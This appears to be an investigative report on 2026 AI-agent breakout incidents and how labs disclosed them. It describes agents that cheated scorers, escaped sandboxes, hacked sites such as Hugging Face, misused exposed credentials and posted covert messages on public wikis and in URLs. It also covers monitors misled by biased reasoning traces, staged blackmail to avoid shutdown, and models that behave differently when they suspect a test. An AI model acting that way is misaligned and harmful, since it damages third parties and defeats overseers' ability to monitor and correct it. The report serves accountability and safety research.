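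Anthropic also tested the idea by taking a copy of the model from midway through training and giving it more of these exercises. The copy then averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This is the closest Anthropic comes to showing a cause in training, because the two models share a starting point. The company still says it found no single root cause.

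Other parts of the account need more caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier and says it did worse than every other production model across its simulated replications, but its own charts only partly support this. Mythos 5 does stand out in the replicated hacking exercise. On the ten-point scale, however, seven older Claude models had worse averages, and in a test of escapes from a simulated sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70 per cent of runs, compared with 59 per cent for Mythos 5. Blaming one bad model that has since been replaced is also convenient for a company with newer models to sell.

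AI models also graded most of the results, since there were too many for people to read. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages, which is sensible because a grader that overcounts will usually do so in both conditions. Another weakness is that each replay of an edited log begins with the model's earlier misbehaviour in its context, which may encourage more.

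METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents, though it has released other work on Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's internal risk report. A November study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. For now, the revised explanation is Anthropic's own. It is better than the July one because it draws on experiments as well as traces, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the results.

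### What the Hugging Face agents were after

There are three accounts of what OpenAI's agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to their exercises. The METR and Redwood researchers concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI said they were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist.

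The accounts from METR and OpenAI may both be right. An agent that wrongly inferred a hidden check would have good reason to investigate the scorer, so METR would be describing what the agents looked for, and OpenAI the mistake that led them to look. The idea that the agents were stealing answers is harder to reconcile with these accounts. It was a natural first guess for the victim, which could then see what the agents did on its servers but not what they had written to one another.

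The right fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get the answers, a lab should keep answer files out of reach. If they were trying to fool the scorer, hiding the answers will achieve little, and the lab has to secure the scoring and stop rewarding models that cheat it. If they were trying to pass a check that didn't exist, clearer instructions might have prevented much of the trouble. Resampling could help here, as it did for Mythos 5. Researchers could put the answers within an agent's reach and see whether it still tried to fool the scorer, or tell it plainly that there was no further check and see whether it stopped.

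For its September assessment, Anthropic tested models in a simplified copy of the attack, with an exercise that no model could complete honestly, a message board where other agents had left notes, and a simulated Hugging Face. The researchers made the break-in easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of eight production Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. This makes it more plausible that a habit of cheating, learned in training, contributed to the real attack. It can't show that OpenAI's models had learned such a habit, or what any of the 700 agents was looking for.

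Lemieux and Abouzeid avoid the question of motive. They borrow from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that people invent illegitimate methods when a goal matters a great deal and the legitimate route is closed. An agent with an impossible exercise is in that position, whatever goes on inside it. When they write that an agent "believed" or "sought" something, they mean only that its trace contained words to that effect. Their theory fits all three accounts, so it can't show which is right. Whichever is right, the theory suggests giving agents an approved way to stop. The research model's behaviour supports this, since it quit every time once it had a penalty-free exit soon enough. The exit also has to work, as the Opus 4.6 incident shows.

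### Why traces are weak evidence of motive

In the clearest experiments on whether reasoning traces are faithful, researchers plant a cause for the model's answer in advance. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

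Those models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the Mythos 5 experiments show that the problem still exists. It is worse in a real incident because nobody planted the cause, so an investigator who reads a plausible reason in a log has no known cause to check it against.

Anthropic also used tools that turn a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool produced text suggesting that the environment was real. The model may have registered something it did not write down, but the tool can produce false text, and Anthropic calls the result weak evidence. Anthropic still trusts traces and answers to questions more than these tools or resampling, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two.

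A biased reasoning trace can mislead software too. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 log through an AI monitor that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to treat them as having no real consequences. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

Traces are still useful for finding out what information a model had and which options it considered. Without one, the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in, because only the model's written recognition of a real company revealed that anyone had been harmed. Mythos 5 wrote in its trace that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet", which undermined its later excuse. But a lab makes a mistake when it treats the reason a model gives as the cause of its behaviour.

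Labs can also make reasoning traces less informative by trying to improve them. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A lab that trained its models to stop writing suspicious things might learn less from their logs, even if the logs looked cleaner.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Staged experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers control the situation and can repeat it. The best-known is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study that tested 16 models in simulated companies. In the blackmail scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in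 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

These figures come from 2025 models in one carefully built situation, which critics thought was too artificial. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers then had attributed human abilities to animals based on striking anecdotes, often without proper controls or a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in studies that describe a model as plotting or wanting to survive. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, also dismissed such scenarios as contrived.

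Lynch and colleagues had conceded much of this in their paper. They had deliberately removed the harmless options, and had placed the affair and the shutdown so close together that a model might well treat them as a cue. They also knew of no such case in real use. They argued that a safety test should look for failures before they hurt anyone, which requires creating conditions that are still rare.

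The incidents of 2026 strengthen that defence in one respect. An impossible exercise, a false statement about internet access, no limits on where to search, and a real company with the same name as the fictional target all came together by accident. A critic would surely have called that combination contrived if a researcher had designed it. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. Odd situations arise when a lab runs hundreds of thousands of tests, and a model that behaves well only in ordinary situations is not safe enough.

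The incidents don't support the more dramatic reading of the blackmail study, in which a model schemes to preserve itself. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of its four cases. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism therefore still applies to claims about motive, although the complaint about artificial scenarios is now somewhat weaker.

### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic has since recreated the summer's circumstances in its staged tests. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. An AI auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

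In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was at least partly fake, and it was correct. The exercise can't easily distinguish a model that attacks an imaginary company because it has worked out that the company is imaginary, which does no harm, from a dangerous model that reaches the same conclusion whenever it would be convenient.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave worse. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The effect may differ because the blackmail scenario resembles a test of the model's conduct, while a hacking exercise resembles a game in which the goal is to break in. A lab can't correct for a model's suspicion by assuming that it always shifts the result in the same direction.

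More recent results have the same weakness. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* ("Anthropic set 1,700 traps for Claude to see whether it escapes") describes tests called Siren, in which models did dull maintenance work in 26 deliberately flawed sandboxes, with useful credentials or files outside. The four newest models misused these in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent and Mythos 5 in 25.8 per cent. But the newest models also raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones. The researchers could not say whether the newest models were more careful because of their training or because they suspected a test.

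The choice of test also affects the numbers a good deal. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on another set of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 per cent of them and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Both sets of tests show a large improvement, but a model has no single escape rate independent of the tasks and the definition of misuse.

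Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' restraint, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In September, Anthropic had credited training. Its experiment with the extra practice exercises is decent evidence that training helps, but it also took place in simulations, so it doesn't rule out awareness of being tested.

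### What published code can settle

Lynch and colleagues published the code for their blackmail scenarios, and Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript and a version of its auditing software, Petri. Anyone with access to the models can use this material to check whether a reported percentage is roughly right and whether the grader counted sensibly. They can also change the scenario. If the blackmail disappears when the executive's affair is mentioned three emails earlier, or when the model has somebody to complain to, the original result is weaker evidence of a general tendency and stronger evidence that the wording mattered. Summerfield and colleagues wanted this sort of control, which doesn't require anyone to trust Anthropic.

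The main practical obstacle to checking a lab's explanation is lack of access. The public release of the auditing tool Petri has fewer features than the version Anthropic uses. The models in the incidents also ran without the filters that block hacking on Anthropic's public products. Those filters would have cut off each of the three main incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, or fragments of text, before the model had done anything. An outsider with an ordinary account can therefore read the Mythos 5 transcript, but only Anthropic or a reviewer with special access can repeat the experiments that changed the company's mind about it.

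Even a perfect replication would not show how often such conditions arise in real offices. If removing a particular cue stops the behaviour, that is good evidence that the cue caused it in the experiment, but a past incident may have been caused by something the experimenters did not think to vary. Published tests also become less informative over time. The blackmail scenario has been on the internet, with extensive commentary, since June 2025, and newer models have probably been trained on it. If a newer model refuses to blackmail anyone, that could be because it is safer or because it recognised the scenario.

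## What did outsiders find before the labs disclosed it?

On 4 September 2026, four researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been using an almost abandoned German wiki as a message board. OpenAI had very probably known about it for more than two months. Other outsiders then found traces of agents on dozens more sites. These findings are the best check so far on how complete the labs' disclosures are, though they cover only agents that left public traces.

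### How the researchers found the wiki

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported their findings in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, and Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes how researchers with no tip to work from started looking for agents on the open web after the Hugging Face break-in. A browser normally sends one kind of request to read a page and another to change it. A sandbox can block the second kind, but some old websites accept changes through the first. The researchers asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what software had this fault. It suggested early wikis, among other things, and then named UseModWiki, a program more than 20 years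 old. In late August the search led them to DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers that people had edited only 20 times in a decade.

The agents were doing a timed research exercise. Microlink (2026), a company whose web service they used, describes five questions, with a long gap after the first and only seconds to answer the later ones. The agents posted answers and useful links to help one another. They tried out edits on another wiki on 11 May and started editing DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

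Agents also posed as the site's moderators, looked for security holes in the wiki, and tried to predict which questions they would get next. The researchers could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning traces, so they call their account a "best guess". They don't know whether the exercise was part of training or testing. They think this group of cooperating agents was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

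### Were the agents really OpenAI's?

About half of the agents had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026), the Reuters report that broke the story, describes several other links to OpenAI, some of which would be much easier to fake than others.

| Link | What the researchers saw | How easily someone could fake it |
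|---|---|---|
| Names | About half referred to OpenAI | Very easily, by typing them |
| Network addresses | Much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses | Easily, by renting machines there |
| Speed and subject | Thousands of posts at superhuman speed about test-like questions | With some money and skill, by running many agents |
| Timing | Posts collapsed a day after OpenAI staff apparently found the wiki | With patience, because the wiki publishes visitors' addresses and a hoaxer could watch for OpenAI's |
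| Staff visits | Visitors from OpenAI's network opened the wiki repeatedly | Only with access to OpenAI's network or the wiki's server |

Microlink wrote that the attribution rested on the names the agents gave themselves, but OpenAI's visits to the wiki are much stronger evidence. The visits alone show only that OpenAI was interested, and its staff might well look at a wiki where strangers were using the company's name. However, the agents stopped just after OpenAI looked. If they belonged to someone else, that person would have had to stop them at the same time, which is possible but far-fetched.

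OpenAI then confirmed that the swarm was its own, and a company is unlikely to falsely admit to something so embarrassing. The confirmation covers the wiki but not every later find with a similar username, since anyone could copy the names once the researchers had published them.

### Eighteen thousand posts or fifteen thousand edits?

The researchers counted about 18,000 posts, Seetharaman and Satter more than 15,000 edits, and Microlink about 14,600 "recovered" edits. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) refers to nearly 20,000 messages. The figures probably differ because the sources counted different things. The agents used several wikis. The largest totals seem to include all of them, while Seetharaman and Satter counted only edits on DseWiki. Microlink's figure appears to cover edits whose text the researchers could restore. The senator's figure looks like 18,000 rounded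 up.

All of these totals are probably too low. DseWiki's archive keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, and another wiki's keeps only those longer than 100, so short messages may be missing. A few deleted pages also can't be recovered. None of the totals gives the number of agents. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 distinct names, but an agent could use several names or share one with other agents.

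### When OpenAI knew

Someone at OpenAI very probably knew by about 21 June, the day before the edits stopped. Reuters' unnamed sources said only that officials had learned of the episode "weeks" before September. Both dates could be right if the staff who stopped the agents in June did not tell senior people until later. OpenAI has not cleared this up. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company did not say in its public statement what it had known or when.

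OpenAI had two obvious opportunities to mention the wiki before the researchers did. The first was its 26 August report on the Hugging Face breach, which described notes that agents had left for one another inside OpenAI's own systems since May but did not mention the public wiki. OpenAI later said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report. That is fair given the report's subject, but the omission left readers with much too narrow an idea of where agents had been communicating.

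The outside reviewers could not have filled the gap either. Redwood Research states that their work focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and that earlier incidents from training were out of scope. According to a letter from Texas congressman Greg Casar, they could not investigate anything before 26 June, four days after the wiki went quiet.

That letter, Casar (2026), also describes the second opportunity. On 10 August, Casar asked OpenAI how many times its models had got onto the internet without authorisation, and how often in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its limits. OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a footnote, it acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. Casar complained about the footnote on 2 September, two days before the public heard of the wiki.

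The footnote is weaker evidence than it appears because it may have referred to the trouble inside OpenAI's systems in May and June, which the company had already described. But Casar's questions clearly covered the wiki, and OpenAI did not answer them.

### The charge of concealment

Two of Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials had kept the wiki quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". Willison calls this denial narrow, and it is, because it does not address resistance from other colleagues or the decision not to publish.

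OpenAI's main defence, made afterwards, was that the wiki was a case of misalignment similar to others it had disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concedes that the wiki revealed no new abilities, but argues that it supplied important missing evidence because the agents' task was harmless. His argument is stronger. All summer, people had explained the agents' break-ins as a by-product of hacking tests, but that explanation cannot apply to the wiki agents, which were looking up statistics.

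Willison found a cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was on public websites. But a lab doesn't need a plan to keep quiet, and the evidence had gone unread for two months on a site that hardly anyone visited.

### The volunteers

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, found more sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which soon counted at least 14 sites with likely agent activity. Most finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company's agents had written them.

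Reuters compared the work of six sets of investigators in Satter and Seetharaman (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. All those it spoke to reported more than ten further sites. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI reported 18, and Von Arx's group reported 23. Many had searched for the same strings of data that appeared on the German wiki, or for the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Von Arx warned that all the estimates were incomplete.

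Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found that agents had gone beyond unwanted posting. They had searched the web for access keys that other people had carelessly left exposed, and had used them to get public crime statistics from an FBI site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, quotes the researchers' caution that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database".

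Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes about 1,000 more messages that the security company found. These agents had packed their messages into long web addresses instead of posting them on a page, and search tools that catalogue links had recorded the addresses. Most of the messages match the wiki swarm's tasks and tools. About a third concern subjects the original report doesn't mention, including a cycle race in South Africa, and Zenity calls their connection to the swarm unconfirmed.

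The catalogues recorded the messages between 10 May and 20 July. If the later messages are recent and came from the same swarm, OpenAI's apparent intervention in June did not stop it completely. But a catalogue may record an address long after someone creates it. Zenity also points out that the catalogues find an address through pages that link to it, and nobody has found those pages. They may be further message boards.

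### Transluce and the earlier traces

The AI oversight lab Transluce found signs of agent activity from well before May. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined records from urlquery.net, a security service that opens links for users and logs what happens. They identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

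Cable and colleagues' firmer evidence begins on 6 March, when an agent tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then used a service that converts web pages into text, and finally put a small program into a web address. From mid-April, thousands of requests used this last technique. They targeted many of the same data sources as the wiki swarm, and they fell sharply on the same day as the wiki edits. That overlap is much stronger evidence of a link to OpenAI than a username would be. The team is less sure about some simpler attempts from November 2025 to get theme-park figures and Thai government data.

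The records also show agents trying to hack three public data sources, each time after ordinary requests had failed. They probed the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the website Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Cable and colleagues link the last two attempts to the swarm that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They found no sign that any attempt succeeded, but they could not see scans that users had marked as private.

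A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) added evidence from a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents had sent more than 200,000 requests through the archive to a US Department of Education site, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Almost all of those fitted one question in DeepSearchQA, a public test written by Google, about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to victims of racial harassment.

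The match is valuable because outsiders seldom learn what task an agent was doing. It is good evidence that someone was training or testing agents on that question. The tag suggests who that was, but it is as easy to fake as a name. Cable and colleagues were more cautious about Library and Archives Canada, where 13 of 899 requests carried attacks. They did not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, although the methods resembled those of its agents.

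The security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours on the same public evidence. In *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), it reports that agents had reached "staging environments", which are test versions of websites. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites*, reports that the company counted 55 other sites that the agents probed. The newspaper also writes that agents erased records to hide what they had done. In their own summary, Majid and colleagues say only that some tactics left records erased or inaccessible. That could happen without any intent to hide, since an agent might choose a service that keeps no records simply because it works.

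### What Wikimedia saw on its own servers

The volunteers had to rely on whatever the web had preserved, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, could investigate its own systems. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, published on 5 October 2026, describes edits by agents that the foundation believed OpenAI operated. Almost all the edits were tests in practice areas that ordinary readers do not see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, probably so that agents could fetch data from other sites through it. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a note-taking tool, and sent millions of automated requests for data.

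Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had coordinated on its systems or compromised them. It said the traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of a data service in May. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) put this more strongly, saying the agents "seemed" to have triggered a disruption. OpenAI thanked Wikimedia for its findings and said the two were analysing the activity together. OpenAI has not verified the link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

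Several people noticed the agents' effects months before anyone explained them. The German moderator saw spam, and Wikimedia had an outage. Microlink noticed about 200,000 unusual requests in June, judged them a tiny part of its traffic, and let them continue. It learned what some of them were when it found its name in the researchers' data.

### The dates compared

The Australian government made the Medicare case public. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public medicine data got into a portal for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files. Officials said the portal held no individual medical information and that the underlying Medicare systems were safe. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. One day earlier, Reuters had published OpenAI's statement that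 its review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That may have been true, but the company presumably knew about the Medicare incident by then, and its statement did not mention it.

Meta and Google have also reported incidents. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* covered Meta's and said that labs and the UK AI Security Institute had taken days to notice escapes from their tests. It also repeated Willison's 6 August joke that Google needed to catch up, so Google's disclosure apparently came after that date.

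The table lists the main cases of 2026 in the order they began, with Meta's and Google's last. A dash means the detail is not established.

| Case | Event | Who detected it | When the lab knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | By 9 September | — | 9 September |
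| Anthropic's other three break-ins | By July | Anthropic, searching old test runs | July | Two of the three by publication | July |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | 5 May to 18 June | — | — | — | By 23 September, through third parties |
| Wikimedia (OpenAI, it believes) | May onwards | Wikimedia | — | — | 5 October |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May to 2 July | A moderator, who saw spam; researchers in late August | Very probably about 21 June | The wiki's host had heard nothing by 9 September | 4 September |
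| US Department of Education (probably OpenAI) | 17 June | Transluce | — | Transluce told it on 25 September | Late September |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | OpenAI, apparently | By 10 September | 10 September | 23 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25 to 28 July | The institute | — | — | By 5 August |
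| Meta's test incident | — | — | — | — | August |
| Google's test incident | — | — | — | — | After 6 August |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it three days after the attack ended, and the institute reported its findings about a week after its tests. The institute's report, which Willison (2026) quoted on 5 August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Deciding to disclose was easier for the institute than it would be for a lab, because it was reporting on other companies' models, although the faulty test was its own.

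OpenAI contacted Hugging Face quickly once it understood what had happened. But Helmut Leitner, the retired developer who hosts the German wiki and five other affected sites, said on 9 September that the company had not been in touch. The wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

### What public traces cannot show

Outsiders can find an agent only if it wrote to or passed through a system that keeps public records. The German wiki kept old versions of its pages, so the researchers could rebuild what the moderator had deleted. A text-sharing site that deletes its pages after a day would have left them nothing to recover. Outsiders could not see the message boards inside OpenAI's own systems, although those boards did far more damage. Public records also show what agents asked for more reliably than what they received, and Majid and colleagues say public evidence cannot rule out that the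 agents obtained something sensitive.

The searches also tend to find more of what people already know about, because most began with the wiki agents' names, questions and the tools they used most. Zenity could detect only messages that started with one kind of web service. An agent that worked alone, used no distinctive name and broke directly into a company's server would escape all these searches, and only the company or the lab could discover it.

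Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, making a second catch, and counting how many marked fish turn up again. The same method can estimate the total number of websites from two searches. Yoon found 18 and DeGraff at least 10. If, hypothetically, six sites were on both lists, the estimated total would be 18 × 10 ÷ 6 = 30. But this assumes that the two searches were independent. If both men followed similar clues, they would find the same sites more often than by chance, and the estimate would be too low. It would also miss sites where the agents had left none of those clues.

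Labs can look where outsiders can't, but their searches are also incomplete. Anthropic, for example, missed a fourth break-in. Casar asked OpenAI about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied them. Searching may also get harder, because OpenAI found in tests that the reasoning traces of its newer model, Astra, reveal considerably less about possible misbehaviour.

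Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or safeguards. Most of these seem to come from internal safety tests, some of which invite models to misbehave, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. The figure does suggest that the published cases are a very small selection, and only the two companies know how they chose them.

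Even the lab that built a model may not know about some incidents. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report from October that models including GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5 tried to get past website restrictions while being run on public tests. People can run open models such as GLM on their own machines, where the developer has no logs to search.

### Not knowing and not telling

A long delay before disclosure can mean that a lab did not know about an incident, or that it knew and kept quiet. Anthropic's delay in disclosing its break-ins was mainly of the first kind, since it published the first three in the same month that it searched for them. It is still partly at fault, because it had held the record of the fourth since January, and a lab that rarely checks its logs will find few incidents to disclose.

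An engineer who found agents cheating on a research exercise in June might reasonably have treated it as a training fault, stopped the run and told nobody outside the team. This could explain why OpenAI didn't mention the wiki in June and July. The explanation doesn't work for late August if Reuters' sources are right that officials knew by then, because the company was at the time writing a public account of its agents' message boards and answering a congressman who had asked about other cases. OpenAI most likely decided not to disclose the wiki. The claim that its lawyers obstructed an investigation is less certain, because it rests on unnamed sources and the company denies it.

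Outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion. If it discovered the intrusion in early September while reviewing old logs, it told Australia promptly, but if its staff knew in June, it left the Australian government unaware for almost three months. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the date an employee first saw the evidence.

Senator Blumenthal asked in a letter how OpenAI failed to notice thousands of messages over several weeks, while Mowshowitz objects that it noticed and said nothing. Both are probably right about the wiki, but about different periods. OpenAI seems to have missed the agents' posts for four weeks, until about 21 June, and then to have kept quiet about them for another eleven weeks.

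## Can fabricated evidence discredit true reports of AI incidents?

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer about to leave an unnamed food delivery company. He accused the company of cheating its customers and drivers. Most seriously, he said an algorithm gave drivers a "desperation score" for accepting badly paid orders, then hid better orders from the most desperate drivers. The story was a hoax. When reporters asked for proof, he sent them a staff badge and an internal document that he had made with AI.

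The Reddit post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. Nobody knows how many people believed the post, and some readers were sceptical. But Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reports that some news outlets gave the claims credibility before other journalists exposed the hoax.

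The source behind the Reddit post sent Casey Newton of *Platformer* a photo of an Uber Eats badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas, with "Confidential" across every page. Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first, although it was oddly convenient that a paper supposedly about one scoring system backed up every other accusation in the post, including some about evading regulators. The source also spelled much worse in conversation than in his post. Newton became suspicious when the source told him that rival reporters had the paper, asked when the story would appear, and could not suggest a colleague who might explain the document.

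Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, a watermark Google embeds in images made with its AI. Gemini reported that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted his account. *The Verge* had also received a badge. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* points out that this badge read "Uber Eats" rather than "Uber".

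### Leaks from AI labs

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have trusted a document like this largely because it would have taken so long to forge. Now a forger needs only minutes. AI labs would be easy subjects because they publish long system cards and incident reports that a model can imitate, and because the real incidents of 2026 would make an invented one plausible, just as the delivery companies' real misconduct helped the hoaxer. A reasoning trace would be even easier to fake, since a genuine one is also text that a model wrote.

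Reporting from anonymous sources can still be good evidence. Reuters had several sources on the German wiki, and its reporters presumably knew who they were, even though readers don't. The delivery hoaxer, by contrast, was anonymous to everyone. A leaked document whose source nobody has identified deserves much less trust than reporting like Reuters', and its length and technical detail should count for very little.

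The questions a reporter asks to expose a forger can also drive away a real whistleblower. A lab employee who fears for his job may refuse to give his name and have no colleague willing to talk. He might have a chatbot rewrite his message to disguise his style, so signs of AI writing don't show that his claims are false. The reporter would do better to ask for a fact that someone else can check, such as an internet address that should appear in a victim's logs.

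Forgeries can also harm a true leak directly, because a company that finds one forged page in a batch of real ones has an excuse to dismiss them all. Mixing real and forged material can instead make the fakes more convincing. Newton recalls that this happened in 2017, when Russian military intelligence mixed real and fake emails in its leak about Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign. Even a forgery that nobody publishes uses up time. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told Newton that the hoax had taken hours away from real leads.

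### People posing as rogue agents

The best-documented fakes about AI behaviour come from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. Agents there seemed to found a religion, invent a private language and declare humanity obsolete. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post calling for private spaces where humans could not watch. *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post, according to *Business Today* (2026). *Complex* reports that Peter Girnus claims to have written it in 20 minutes, but his claim may also be false.

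The site made such fabrication easy. According to Fortune (2026), the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million supposed agents, and that the site could not distinguish an AI from a person running a script. Some of the alarming posts came from bots that people had instructed to write them. Daily Dot describes an X user who showed how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Some viral screenshots showed posts that had never existed on the site.

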